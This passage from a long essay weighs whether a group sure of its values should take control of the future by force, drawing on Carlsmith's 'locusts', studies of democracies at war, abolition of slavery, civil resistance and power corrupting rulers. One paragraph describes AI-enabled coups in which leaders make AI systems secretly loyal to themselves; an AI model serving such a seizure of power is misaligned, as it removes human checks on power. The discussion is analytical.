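In *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) looks for cases in which good values would be a handicap. He first sets aside some easier problems. Biological humans will almost certainly be unable to compete with advanced AI as workers, but that doesn't mean human values will lose. When parents hire a security guard to protect their children, the guard does the work, but the parents choose its purpose based on their values. AI systems could likewise do the work while humans set the goals.

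Carlsmith then distinguishes two kinds of "alignment tax", the competitive disadvantage of having AI systems pursue good aims. The first is technical. For example, it may be harder to train a system to do good than to get clicks, because clicks are easier to measure. The second comes from the aims themselves. A system that refuses to lie may lose to one that lies, even if engineers can make both do exactly what their owners want. Progress in AI safety could remove the first kind without reducing the second.

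Carlsmith also separates competition that everyone would like to stop from competition that suits one side. In an arms race, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else, so both gain if they can trust each other. He is fairly optimistic about such cases, because better technology may make promises easier to keep. But he thinks some rivals could have no interest in stopping.

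His main example is a group he calls locusts, who want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose that burning a whole galaxy as fuel lets a fleet travel to the next one 1 per cent faster. Someone who wants happy people would hate to do this, and so would someone who wants paperclips, since neither can use a burned galaxy. The two could agree not to do it, but locusts would refuse to join them because they like burning galaxies. Over ten billion light years, a rival who travels 1 per cent slower ends up 100 million light years behind, a much bigger gap than the hundredth of a light year in Shulman's example.

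Shulman answers that good people can also burn resources in this way, as long as they gain more than they use up. They can stop when few unclaimed galaxies remain, since there is little left to race for. This might keep the odds nearly even, but only by raising d, because the galaxies they burn can no longer be used for happy people.

The locusts' gain would depend on the physics of space travel and war, on which Carlsmith says he is no expert. One commenter on the talk puts the chance that defenders would have the advantage in space at about 80 per cent. Places in space are far apart and take a lot of resources to reach, so whoever gets to a galaxy first could probably hold it with few resources. On that estimate, doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20 per cent of the future's expected value. The commenter admits that the most efficient structures in space might be easy targets,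 which would make defence take more resources.

The same commenter thinks there is roughly a 40 per cent chance that someone could deliberately cause vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If so, a losing side might be able to destroy what the sides were fighting over. This would make the fight much more dangerous for everyone without improving the losing side's odds of winning.

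Locusts are an extreme case, and Carlsmith also lists more ordinary handicaps. The most effective strategy might involve suffering or tyranny that good people would refuse to cause. They might also have to protect frail humans, spend resources making sure their successors share their values, or stop to think while others act. It might also be easier to persuade people of other values. A comment on the talk gives the example of a race to launch space probes, which would penalise anyone who wanted to reflect first.

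Carlsmith thinks the success of liberal societies over the past century is weak evidence that good values do well in competition, because a century tells us little about all the political systems that people could try. Moorhouse and MacAskill add in their Forethought essay that liberal values may have spread by luck, or because societies that hold them do better economically after industrialisation. If the reason is economic, it may stop applying once human labour has no economic value.

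These reasons suggest that good values would lose to some possible rival, but the group with a tenth only has to beat the rivals it actually faces. Carlsmith concedes this when a questioner points out that bad people can have handicaps too. He calls it a little unfair that he gets to choose whichever rival would beat good values, since a different bad group might also refuse to lie or have vulnerable people to protect. He also doubts that competitors can be ranked in a single order from weakest to strongest, because a shark would beat a gorilla in water but lose to it on land. His list is therefore better evidence that good values have no general advantage than that they have a large disadvantage against any particular enemy.

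### When competition changes the winners

The struggle can also change what a group wants, even if the group wins. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" when competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. The rise of farming may be an example. Farmers could get more food from the same land than hunter-gatherers, so they became more numerous and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, farming spread to nearly everyone, although early farmers were less well nourished and had more diseases than the people they displaced.

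Digital minds could change in the same way, and much faster, since their owners could copy and edit them. Assadi says the philosopher Nick Bostrom has raised the possibility that such minds could lose the capacity for conscious experience because it doesn't help them compete. Carlsmith compares consciousness in that situation to holidays in a very demanding job, where employers allow only as much time off as the work requires. Assadi says the economist Robin Hanson has described a similar process in space, in which settlers who use resources for anything except making more settlers gradually lose out to those who don't.

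Competition doesn't seem nearly as harsh today. Many countries restrict nuclear power more than fossil fuels, for instance, even though this probably makes them less competitive. Assadi gives two reasons to think that this freedom to make less competitive choices may be temporary. Technology currently changes too quickly for competition to eliminate every practice that is inefficient at a given stage, but competition may have time to do so if progress slows. And Hanson has argued that people may not stay rich. If there is a limit to the wealth anyone can get from a fixed stock of resources, income per person must eventually stop growing, and a rising population could then bring it down to subsistence.

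Assadi thinks a world government, strong coordination between many states, or a large advantage for defenders might prevent an evolutionary future. If nothing else could prevent it, its probability is at least the probability that all three fail. Someone who gives each an even chance of preventing it, assuming the ones before have failed, should put the probability of an evolutionary future at one in eight or more.

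This is a point in favour of force, because conquest is one way to create a world government, which could then ban the practices that were eroding what matters. If a bargain would leave everyone competing until little of value remained, b would be low, and the group with a tenth would have more reason to fight. But states could also restrain competition by agreement.

The conquerors would also have to keep their values during and after the war, while their generals and officials competed for promotion. Assadi suggests that AI could help, since AI systems need not age or die, and their owners could restore an earlier version if a system's goals drifted. But fanatics could preserve their values in the same way.

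Carlsmith is torn about whether to restrain competition. He thinks the best futures would probably require a good deal of restraint, at least on anything like locusts. But he worries that the attempt could end in totalitarian rule or stagnation, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that they couldn't overthrow him.

Losing might not be a complete disaster, so l could be above zero. Carlsmith points out that even locusts would need to be very intelligent to build spaceships, and that consciousness might come with such intelligence. Moorhouse and MacAskill's Forethought essay notes that people with almost any goal will need knowledge and engineering, which may be valuable in themselves. But they expect people to produce less of a good when they want it only as a means to something else. Someone who loves owning books will probably have more of them than someone who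 just wants to be well read. And if the most competitive way of life involves a lot of suffering, l could be negative.

### The likely size of the edge

The edge, a, could have a wide range of values, and no one has measured it. A value between a half and 2 seems reasonable for a fight against ordinary human rivals. An edge of a half would cut the group's chance of winning to about 5 per cent at m = 1 and 0.6 per cent at m = 2. For an even chance in a war that starts soon, the group would need an edge of at least 9, and none of the advantages of good values looks close to that large. Patience could provide that edge over a century or so, but a group that can wait that long has little reason to fight now.

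| Trait | Effect on p | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Patience | Raises it | Rivals are less patient, and the lock-in is many decades away |
| Willingness to share with outsiders | Raises it | Others trust the group, and it gives up part of the prize |
| Concern for people outside the group | Raises it | Those people have some power and can join the fight |
| Loyalty within the group | Little or no difference | Fanatics are often just as loyal |
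| Wanting to spend resources on happy lives | Lowers it slightly | The group can wait until the race is over; the cost is greater if it has to keep defending itself |
| Refusal to lie, threaten or cause suffering | Lowers it | These methods work, rivals use them, and a good reputation doesn't make up the difference |
| Caution and reflection | Lowers it | Speed matters more than avoiding mistakes |
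| Having vulnerable people to protect | Lowers it | The enemy has fewer of them |
| Dislike of waste | Lowers it | Waste brings a real gain in speed or strength, and rivals don't mind it |

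## Reading the record of wars and forced reforms

If good values gave people a large advantage in a fight, the better side should have won most past conflicts between well-matched opponents. A single war can't show whether this happened, because weather, disease and bad generals decide so many wars. But political scientists have tallied the outcomes of dozens of wars, which helps to estimate p. Historians and economists have also studied what happened when people used force to end slavery or set up democracies, which helps to estimate d and q.

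### Truth and persecution

The philosopher John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), called it a pleasant falsehood that truth always triumphs over persecution. He claimed that the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther and was put down every time. His examples include the Lollards in England, the Hussites in Bohemia, the Albigensians in southern France and Savonarola in Florence. Even after Luther, he argued, persecution worked wherever rulers kept it up. Catholic rulers rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire, and he thought the same would probably have happened in England if Queen Mary had lived or Queen Elizabeth had died. On his account, the early Christians survived because Roman emperors persecuted them only occasionally and left them alone for long periods in between.

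Mill's explanation is close to premise 3. He argues that people are no more zealous for truth than for error, and that enough punishment will usually stop either from spreading. He says persecution failed only where the heretics were too strong to persecute effectively, which corresponds to a large s.

He did think truth had one advantage. If rulers stamp out a true opinion, somebody will probably rediscover it, and sooner or later it will reappear when nobody can suppress it. But that can take centuries, and later people must be free to act on what they find. A lock-in would take away that freedom, so the group with a tenth of all power can't count on a second chance.

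Mill's examples are also a biased sample. He could name the Lollards because something like their view later won in the country where he was writing. A true opinion that persecution destroyed so thoroughly that nobody thought of it again couldn't appear on anyone's list. A Catholic could also read the same list as evidence that error usually loses.

Kant had argued more generally in *Perpetual Peace* (1795) that "right is not decided" by victory. States have no court to appeal to, so they pursue their claims by war, and each is the judge in its own case. Kant's point would stand even if the better side had won every war, just as a court that decided cases by tossing coins would not be weighing evidence even if every verdict happened to be right. He adds that a peace treaty ends one war but not the state of war, because someone can always find a new pretext for fighting.

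### Do democracies win more often?

Nobody has a good dataset of wars that records which side was morally right. The closest substitute is a long debate among political scientists about whether democracies win wars more often than other states. Many people expected democracies to do badly. Tocqueville thought they were worse at foreign affairs, and John F. Kennedy said that a democracy was at a disadvantage against a system built for war.

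Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, concluded that the pessimists were wrong. They took wars between states since 1815 from the standard Correlates of War database and used the POLITY database to score each government from −10 (most autocratic) to 10 (most democratic). Each of their 197 observations was one country's victory or defeat in one war. Democracies won just over three quarters of the time. When they attacked, they won 14 times out of 15 (93 per cent), compared with 60 per cent for dictatorships that attacked. When others attacked them, they won 12 times out of 19 (63 per cent), compared with 34 per cent for dictatorships that were attacked.

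Reiter and Stam think elected leaders choose their wars more carefully than dictators do. An elected leader who starts and loses a war will probably lose office, whereas a dictator can often survive a defeat through repression. In the *Exchange on Democracy and Victory* (Ball, Reiter and colleagues, 2011), Reiter adds that a free press and officers promoted on merit give elected leaders better information about which wars they can win. Kant predicted some of this caution. He thought citizens who have to fight and pay for a war will hesitate to start one, while a monarch can go to war as casually as he would arrange a party.

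Reiter and Stam also think soldiers from democracies show more initiative and have better leaders on the battlefield. They reject some of the more familiar explanations, such as democracies being richer or coming to one another's rescue.

Only the claim about soldiers offers much encouragement to the group with a tenth of all power. A country that wins by picking beatable opponents has no advantage against an opponent it didn't pick, and a careful leader with a tenth of the power would decline to fight the other nine tenths. Reiter and Stam also argue that democratic governments that act in secret behave more like other governments and start ventures that are bound to fail. People planning to seize the whole future would presumably plan it in secret too.

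In *Democracy and Victory*, Desch (2002) first reproduces the finding that democracies usually win their wars. States that were clearly democratic won 23 of 28 wars (82 per cent), and in a wider set of 51 wars the more democratic side won 36 (71 per cent). He then excludes most of these wars, many of them because he thinks they are unfair tests. In some, one side had more than twice the other's strength on at least two of three measures, such as steel production, troops and population. In others, dictatorships supplied most of the strength on the democracies' side, or one side cared much more than the other about the result.

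The simplest version of the data counts the Second World War, for instance, as one democratic victory, but Desch splits it into three wars. In 1940 Germany quickly defeated Britain, France, Belgium and the Netherlands on the continent, although the two sides were about equally strong. From 1941 the Soviet Union did most of the fighting against Germany, facing roughly 85 per cent of the German army for most of the war. In the Pacific the Allies beat Japan, but they produced 13 times as much iron and steel.

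This leaves 21 fair fights, of which the more democratic side won 12. Nine of the 21 involved a clearly democratic state, and democracies won six of those. Both figures are above half, but a fair coin would land heads at least 12 times in 21 tosses about a third of the time.

Desch's analysis includes too few fair fights to tell whether democracy helps states win wars, which is a weaker result than showing that it has no effect. On Reiter and Stam's original data, a simple statistical model gives a state at the autocratic end of the scale about a 41 per cent chance of winning and a state at the democratic end about 69 per cent. When Desch corrects the coding and keeps only the fair fights, the coefficient for democracy hardly changes (0.0359 before, 0.0364 after). But the number of observations falls from 197 to 34, so the standard error more than doubles and the effect is no longer statistically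 significant.

His better argument is that wealth, education, secure borders and weak neighbours may help a country both to become democratic and to win wars. If these conditions explain democracies' victories, a country should have won about as often before it was democratic as afterwards. Britain won 35 of its 43 wars since 1648 (81 per cent) and eight of its nine wars in the modern database. France, which had fewer of these advantages, won 18 of 31 (58 per cent) and nine of 16 (56 per cent). Britain, Israel and the United States also account for three quarters of the victories won by the most democratic states, so anything peculiar to those three strongly affects the result.

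Alexander Downes objected in *How Smart and Tough Are Democracies?* (2009) that Reiter and Stam had left out draws. When he put them back, democracies were no longer significantly more likely to win, either as attackers or as targets. One of the missing draws was Vietnam. Downes argues that in 1965 President Johnson's officials expected a costly stalemate and escalated anyway, partly because Johnson feared that withdrawing would wreck his domestic programme.

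Reiter replies that Vietnam is an exception, and Downes had written that he did not claim such cases were common. But Downes also thinks the theory is too flexible, because it sometimes predicts that leaders will choose wars they can win and sometimes that they will choose popular wars. A supporter of the theory can then explain a leader's choice of a losing war by its popularity, and the choice of an unpopular war by the victory.

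Between equally strong sides, the edge a is the ratio of wins to losses. Desch's 21 fair fights give 12/9, or about 1.3, though with so few wars the true value could easily be between 0.6 and 3. The uncorrected count of 23 wins and five losses gives 4.6, but only if every one of those wars was between equals. Only the democratic attackers' record of 14 to 1 is above the 9 that the group with a tenth would need for an even chance at m = 1, and by Reiter and Stam's own explanation, much of that record comes from choosing whom to fight.

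### Democracies with bad causes

Researchers who sort wars by type of government count a democracy's win as a democratic victory even if it fought for a bad cause. The 23 victories on Desch's list include the Mexican–American War, in which the United States, which had millions of slaves, took a vast territory from Mexico, which had already abolished slavery. They also include the French Republic's attack on the new Roman Republic in 1849, which put the Pope back in power. Finland's resistance to the Soviet invasion of 1939 counts as a defeat.

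Holding elections would be a poor sign of the correct moral view even if it were a perfect sign of ordinary decency. Most nineteenth-century democracies denied women the vote, and several ruled colonies by force. If a mostly-great future is a narrow target, the views of every government in the database would probably have missed it. These wars show at most that a moderate difference in political decency has brought, at best, a moderate advantage. People who were right about nearly everything might do much better, but history has no example of such people fielding an army.

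### Three ways to end slavery

Slavery offers better evidence about the cost of using force for a good cause, because people ended it in several ways and nearly everyone now agrees who was right. Britain paid its own slaveholders to give up their slaves and used its navy against other countries' slave traders. *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (Kaufmann and Pape, 1999) estimates the cost of the naval campaign. In the United States, slavery ended in a civil war, whose direct cost Goldin and Lewis (1975) estimated in *The Economic Cost of the American Civil War*.

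| Route | Cost in money | Deaths | People freed |
|---|---|---|---|
| British buyout, 1833–38 | £20 million, about 40% of a year's government spending | More than 500 in the Jamaican revolt that came before it | About 800,000 |
| British naval campaign, 1807–67 | Nearly 2% of national income a year | About 5,000 Britons | About 150,000 at sea, plus those whom traders never bought |
| American Civil War, 1861–65 | $6.6 billion, about a year and a half of national output | 620,000 to 750,000 soldiers | About 4 million |

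The British buyout took few lives, but the slaveholders got all the money. Most of the people they had enslaved had to keep working for them, largely without pay, until 1838. The reform also followed a violent revolt by tens of thousands of enslaved people in Jamaica at the end of 1831, which helped persuade Parliament that slavery could not last.

Britain's naval campaign against the slave trade is the best example of a powerful country using force for moral reasons at its own expense. Most of the cost was indirect, because British sugar planters lost business to competitors who could still buy slaves. The patrols alone were not very effective, and traders carried roughly 3 million more people across the Atlantic during those sixty years. The navy did better when it coerced governments. In 1850 British warships entered Brazilian harbours to attack slave ships, and within a few years Brazil,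 then the largest buyer, had almost stopped importing enslaved people.

Kaufmann and Pape trace Britain's antislavery campaign to a deal in Parliament. Evangelical and other devout Protestants cared intensely about slavery and often held the balance of power. Party leaders cared much less about it, but supported the campaign in return for the Protestants' votes. A minority with the right view gained the use of the world's strongest navy by trading its votes. It would almost certainly have lost if it had tried to take over the British state by force.

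Using force for a good purpose also made it easier to use force for other purposes. In 1851 the British navy bombarded Lagos and removed a ruler who would not give up the slave trade. Ten years later Britain annexed the town.

The American Civil War freed by far the most people, and about one soldier died for every five or six people freed. *The Economics of Emancipation* (Goldin 1973) estimates that the government could have bought the freedom of everyone enslaved in 1860 for $2.7 billion, well under half of what the war cost. Gradual schemes would have been cheaper still, because enslaved people would have covered part of the price by working for years before they were freed.

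The argument that the Americans should have paid the slaveholders relies on hindsight, since hardly anyone in 1860 expected such a long and expensive war. Paying them would also have cost about forty times the federal government's annual spending, while Britain paid less than half of its annual spending. And the slaveholders didn't want to sell. In 1862 Lincoln offered federal money to the slave states that had stayed in the Union, and their representatives turned him down. The war probably freed millions of people decades before any deal would have, which is a strong point in favour of force.

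The Union's victory is much weaker evidence that being right helps anyone win. The Union had more than twice the Confederacy's population and most of the country's industry. Its cause did bring in recruits that the Confederacy could not use. About 180,000 Black soldiers, most of them formerly enslaved, served in the Union army and made up roughly a tenth of its troops. This was a real but modest advantage, and it went to the side that was already stronger. The Union also fought at first to keep the country together and made emancipation a war aim later.

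Haiti is the best example of a weaker side winning with a good cause. Enslaved people there rose against their French owners in 1791 and won independence in 1804, helped greatly by yellow fever, which killed much of the army Napoleon sent against them. But in 1825 France sent warships and forced the Haitians to promise 150 million francs in compensation to the former colonists.

The American victors did not keep all they had won either. Twelve years after the war, the last federal troops in the South withdrew from politics, and over the following decades the Southern states took the vote away from most of their Black citizens. Many Black Southerners could not vote again until the 1960s.

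### Democracy by invasion

People who hope to secure a good future by force also have to govern after they win. Governments have often overthrown foreign rulers, and some have tried to leave a democracy behind. Downes and Monten (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, studied seventy cases from the twentieth century. They found that removing the old ruler and holding elections rarely produced a lasting democracy unless the country was already fairly rich, had few deep ethnic or religious divisions and had some experience of representative government.

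West Germany and Japan had all of these advantages after 1945. Both were industrial countries with trained officials, and both had held competitive elections in the 1920s. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill list the two countries among many cases in which outside pressure or conquest changed what people believed. It is hard to deny that the change was large and good, and postwar Germany in particular is evidence against the claim that force can't improve a society's values.

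But the conditions that made it work existed before the invasion. Afghanistan had few of them. The United States and its allies drove the Taliban from power there in 2001 and supported an elected government for twenty years, but that government collapsed within weeks in 2021. Countries that other governments want to invade are usually more like Afghanistan than Germany.

The Allied victory of 1945 also brought dictatorship to much of eastern Europe, because the Soviet Union had done most of the fighting and took control there. The democracies had needed an ally with very different values to win. A group with a tenth of all power would also need allies, and could end up in the same position.

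Kant objects to reforming another country by force, regardless of the outcome. One of his articles for perpetual peace forbids a state to interfere by force in another's constitution or government, because he thinks this violates the rights of an independent people struggling with its own problems. He makes an exception when a country has split in two and each part claims the whole, since there is then no settled constitution to violate. His objection would apply to Germany too if the Allies had invaded only to reform it.

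### Protest and armed revolt

A group can also coerce its opponents without killing them. Strikes, boycotts and mass protests can make a country impossible to govern, so some nonviolent campaigns are contests of force in the sense used here. In *Why Civil Resistance Works*, Chenoweth and Stephan (2011) compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to bring down a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a state. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, compared with 26 per cent for the violent ones.

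They explain the difference mostly by how many people take part. Far more people will join a march than a guerrilla army, and soldiers are more likely to have friends and relatives in a large and varied crowd, so they may refuse to shoot. Five years after a successful nonviolent campaign, the country was also a democracy 57 per cent of the time, compared with less than 6 per cent after a successful violent one.

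Nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less often in recent years. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, extended the count to 627 campaigns up to 2019. After 2010, fewer than 34 per cent of nonviolent campaigns and only 8 per cent of violent ones succeeded, so violence has become even less successful relative to protest. Chenoweth thinks that governments have learned how to deal with mass protest, and that recent movements have been smaller and have relied too much on street demonstrations.

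These comparisons probably overstate how much a movement would gain by giving up its weapons. People are more likely to take up arms when the government is too brutal for protest to work, and in those countries a peaceful campaign might have failed as well. The line between violent and nonviolent campaigns is also blurred, since crowds in many campaigns on the nonviolent list threw stones or burned police stations. Chenoweth and Stephan also count a campaign as a success if it achieved its goals, whatever those goals were, and their nonviolent successes include the Iranian Revolution of 1979.

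The best-known result from this research applies less well to the group with a tenth of the population than it might seem to. In the original data, no campaign failed once 3.5 per cent of the population had actively taken part at its peak, although Chenoweth later found exceptions. A tenth is nearly three times that. But the people in the streets usually had many more sympathisers at home, and they won a change of government, whereas the group with a tenth wants to decide the whole future against the wishes of nearly everyone else. Protest also works because rulers need workers and soldiers, and a ruler with robots to replace both could ignore a general strike.

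### Values inherited from the winners

Everyone who judges these conflicts learned their values in a world that the winners shaped. Reiter and Stam remark that people most often learn the history the victors wrote. Moorhouse and MacAskill raise the same problem for moral progress in general. Modern Western values came out of a particular history, so naturally people who hold them think history has gone in the right direction. If Germany had won the Second World War or the Soviet Union had won the Cold War, they suggest, modern values might be much more authoritarian. People would then presumably cite those victories as evidence that the better side tends to win.

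Pressure can change sincere beliefs as well as behaviour. In the nineteenth century the Mormon Church treated polygamy as part of its religion, and the federal government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against the practice, and most Mormons today disapprove of it. A Mormon who now thinks the government was right may well be correct, but she would probably think so even if the government had been wrong.

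A small model shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the right side wins a share r of all wars. In a fraction c of cases, later people side with the winner just because they grew up with its values, and in the rest they judge correctly. They will then believe that the right side won a share

c + (1 − c)r

of the time. If r is 0.5 and c is 0.6, they will believe that the right side won 80 per cent of its wars, although being right made no difference at all.

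Nobody knows c, but it is clearly less than 1, because people don't always side with the winners. Many descendants of the Europeans who conquered the Americas, for example, think the conquest was a crime. It also helps to look at what people thought before the fighting ended. Enslaved people hated slavery long before anyone defeated the slaveholders, so the case against slavery doesn't depend on the result of the Civil War.

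This check is harder to apply to less obvious changes. Families in rich countries have become much smaller over the past two centuries, and most people see nothing wrong with that. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if American women had kept having four children each, the country would now have over a billion people. A total utilitarian, who wants as much happiness as possible and counts extra happy lives as a benefit, could think this change did more harm than many famous reforms did good. If that view is correct, people have counted a large loss as neutral or even as progress.

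Sorting wars by democracy scores avoids some of the bias, because a government's score doesn't depend on whether it later won. But the people who chose to look at democracy live in a world where democracies won the largest wars of the twentieth century.

### Revised estimates for p, d and q

An edge of 1.3, the figure from Desch's fair fights, would raise the group's chance of winning from 10 to about 13 per cent at m = 1, and from 1.2 to 1.6 per cent at m = 2. Both of the higher figures are probably a little too high, given the bias towards the winners. The good causes that won by force were mostly stronger to begin with, as the Union, the Royal Navy and the Allies were. That fits the default of p = s, with perhaps a small increase for being right.

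Past wars also suggest that d is small when measured against everything humanity could ever do. The Civil War killed about 2 per cent of Americans and the Second World War about 3 per cent of everyone alive, and the survivors of both rebuilt within a few decades. But the historical record could not include a war that left nobody to study it. If a war over the whole future has a one in twenty chance of ending civilisation for good, then d is at least 0.05 on average, however quickly people recover from ordinary wars.

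The record for q is worse. Freeing slaves and holding fair elections are simple aims compared with reaching a mostly-great future, and victors often failed at them or let others undo their work. The successes may also look better than they were, because the people judging them share the victors' values. On the other hand, a group that controlled everything could stay in charge for as long as it took, which no occupying army has been able to do.

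If p is 0.13, d is 0.05 and q is 0.5, and defeat is as bad as extinction, then fighting is worth about 0.06 on the scale from 0 to 1. The value for q is generous and the least certain of the three, since no victor has ever ruled the whole world, let alone everything beyond it.

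## Judging what the winners would do with power

Suppose the group with a tenth of all power fights for the rest and wins. Even though it holds the correct moral view by assumption, q, the fraction of achievable value it would realise, might not be close to 1. One person or a few people usually govern, rather than a whole group, and they would have to keep the correct view, want to act on it, and work out what it requires in situations nobody has faced before.

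### The case for trusting a dictator

Many people think things would probably go well whoever held power, even a world dictator. According to Will MacAskill, some antirealists think so too, although they believe there are no moral facts for the ruler to discover.

The ruler Moorhouse and MacAskill have in mind would get much better advice than any past ruler. They quote Nick Bostrom's suggestion that humans, like dogs walking on their hind legs, may be barely able to do philosophy at all. AI systems might do it well. They could also correct the ruler's factual mistakes, which would settle some apparently moral disputes. For example, two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may only disagree about what effects it would have. With enough computing power, a ruler could also run billions of simulations of himself reflecting for millions of years, from different starting points, and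 compare the results.

A ruler with everything might also find it easy to be generous. Suppose his satisfaction is

w·ln(x) + y

where x is what he spends on himself, y is what he spends on doing good, and w measures how selfish he is. One more unit spent on himself adds w/x, and one more unit spent on doing good adds 1. He therefore stops spending on himself when x = w, and everything beyond that goes to doing good. Even if he is so selfish that w is a million galaxies, he keeps only one in 20,000 of the 20 billion galaxies that humanity could affect.

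If all this is right, though, it is a poor reason to fight. A rival dictator would get the same advice and have the same galaxies to spare, so l, the value after defeat, would be nearly as high as q. The case for force requires that people who start with the right view would keep and refine it, while their rivals would stay wrong however long they thought.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider a position like this, on which people converge with others who share their humanity, religion or moral outlook, but not with outsiders. They find it less plausible than either broad convergence or almost none, because a shared starting point is not enough to bring people to the same narrow target. Something else would be needed, such as much better arguments for the correct view, and those arguments would presumably work on outsiders too.

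### Why a ruler might miss the good

Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most powerful people would try to find out what is best. They distinguish between wanting to do whatever is best and wanting some particular thing that one believes is best. Alice, for example, might devote her life to helping the poor and keep doing so even if she learned that something else mattered more. A ruler like Alice would ask her advisers how to help the poor, but not whether she should. Politicians today choose advisers who broadly share their views, and they don't ask them whether those views are mistaken.

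Even a ruler who is curious about what ethical reflection would conclude may not want to act on it. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine someone buying a birthday present for his partner. He may suspect that after countless years of ethical reflection he would see no good reason to favour his partner over a stranger, but he will probably buy the present anyway.

The rest of their argument depends on whether there are moral truths. If there are, they may be very different from anything people want now. Some philosophers, called internalists, think nobody can sincerely believe an act is wrong without being at least somewhat motivated to avoid it. If they are right, a ruler who likes his present life has a reason not to find out what morality requires, just as people avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. Externalists think a person can hold a moral belief and not care. If they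 are right, a ruler could learn the truth and ignore it, like someone who agrees that he ought to give more to charity and doesn't.

Advisers could try to explain, but the explanation might be too long. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the task to convincing a Sumerian priest in 2500 BCE that online privacy is important. An argument that would persuade the ruler after a million years of thought may not persuade him in an afternoon.

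If there are no moral truths, reflection need not lead people to the same views. People whose values are close now could end up far apart after long reflection, just as two walkers who leave the same spot in slightly different directions will be far apart after a hundred miles. Even two people who both want as much happiness as possible could disagree about which experiences and minds to create, including experiences that no human has ever had. They could also disagree about how to reflect, for example how much weight to give a strong intuition that conflicts with a simple theory.

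Two allies who agreed on everything they discussed during the war could still want incompatible futures after thinking for a thousand years, and only one of them would be in charge.

### Answers on the ruler's behalf

One answer is that people might be able to feel the truth about value. If goodness is a property of experiences, and having a good experience inclines a person to believe that it is good, then rulers could learn what is best by experiencing it. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this but don't think anyone should be confident in it. They add that the best experiences may be so alien that no human could have them and remain human, just as a bat could not know what it is like to be a person and remain a bat.

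Another answer is that even a very weak wish to do good could be enough, but the calculation with w that suggests this assumes the ruler's selfish wants run out. If he wants ever more monuments to himself, his satisfaction is w·x + y, and he spends everything on whichever goal has the larger coefficient. With w at 1.01, he would build monuments in all 20 billion galaxies. The same applies to a ruler devoted to a mistaken ideology instead of monuments.

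Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people with power would converge on the correct moral view and act on it. The best reply is probably that, after a victory, only the rulers would need to do so, and they would come from a group that starts out with the correct view. Most of the remaining risks are more ordinary: the wrong members of the group may end up in charge, power may change them, or their successors may want something else.

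### Who ends up in charge

People who win power have usually tried hard to get it, and some of them want it for bad reasons. Suppose one in ten members of the group would abuse total power, and these members are five times as likely as the others to reach the top, because they want power more and have fewer scruples about how they get it. The chance that a given leader would abuse total power is then 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or about 36 per cent.

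The membership would also change as victory became more likely, because some people would join only to be on the winning side. The Bolsheviks had roughly 24,000 members at the start of 1917 and several hundred thousand by 1921. That year the party expelled well over 100,000 of them, partly to get rid of careerists.

Evidence on who seeks official positions is mixed. For *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) paid students in India according to the dice rolls they reported, with nobody checking. Students whose reports were suspiciously high were more likely to want government jobs. *Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar study in Denmark, where honest students were more likely to prefer public service. A likely reason for the difference is that Danish officials have few chances to take bribes. Control of the whole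 future would offer more chances for abuse than any government job.

Elections seem to help a little with selecting good leaders. *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* (Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple, 2025) cites research which found that democracies are 20 per cent more likely than autocracies to choose highly educated leaders. The paper also points out that a bad autocrat can stay in office for decades, and that autocrats risk no longer getting reliable information. During China's Great Leap Forward, for instance, local officials reported enormous harvests that didn't exist, and the government kept taking grain from starving villages.

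Future technology could change who can seize power. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report for Forethought, point out that past coups needed the cooperation of many people, especially soldiers and officials, who could refuse. If AI systems can do their work, a very small group could seize power without them. The people best placed to try would be heads of state, military commanders and the leaders of AI companies, none of whom got their positions by being right about morality. They might make AI systems loyal to themselves, openly or secretly, or keep the most powerful systems for their own use.

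People who hope the right side will win by force should worry about a leader with an army of loyal machines, even one on their own side. Such a leader could drop the group and its moral view the day after the victory, whereas a leader who needs thousands of willing supporters has to keep at least some of the promises made to them.

### Whether power corrupts

Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt, and absolute power corrupts absolutely, is a claim about what happens to people after they win. The most famous experiment on the subject, the Stanford prison experiment of 1971, is poor evidence for it. Students playing guards mistreated students playing prisoners, apparently because of the power they had been given, but Le Texier (2019), in *Debunking the Stanford Prison Experiment*, found in the archives that the experimenters had coached the guards. When the psychologists Alex Haslam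 and Stephen Reicher ran a similar study for the BBC, the guards were reluctant to use their authority, and the prisoners overthrew them.

Better experiments use real money and vary how much power people have. In *Leader Corruption Depends on Power and Testosterone*, Bendahan and colleagues (2015) let leaders decide how much they and their followers were paid. Some options raised the leader's pay but lowered the group's total. In a study of 478 people, leaders with more followers or more discretion chose these options more often. In a second study, of 240 people, the more honest participants behaved better at first, but honesty did not protect them from the effects of power as the game went on.

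DeCelles and colleagues (2012), in *Does Power Corrupt or Enable?*, found something more encouraging: feeling powerful made people who cared a lot about being moral less selfish, though it made others more selfish. If that is right, a group of sincere moralists might be unusually safe with power. But the experiments involved small sums, and both results need large independent replications before anyone relies on them to predict how a world ruler would behave.

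If power steadily corrupted rulers, their countries' economies should do worse the longer they stayed, and recover more when they died. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, studied leaders who died in office and found that neither a leader's age nor their time in power predicted how growth would change after their death. That counts against a strong version of Acton's claim, though a ruler can become much crueller without affecting the growth rate.

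### The record of autocrats

Jones and Olken mainly wanted to know whether it matters who rules. Leaders often lose office when the economy does badly, so simply comparing growth under different leaders can't answer this. They therefore studied 57 leaders who died of illness or accident in office between 1945 and 2000, because the timing of those deaths had nothing to do with the economy. They compared growth in the five years before each death with growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

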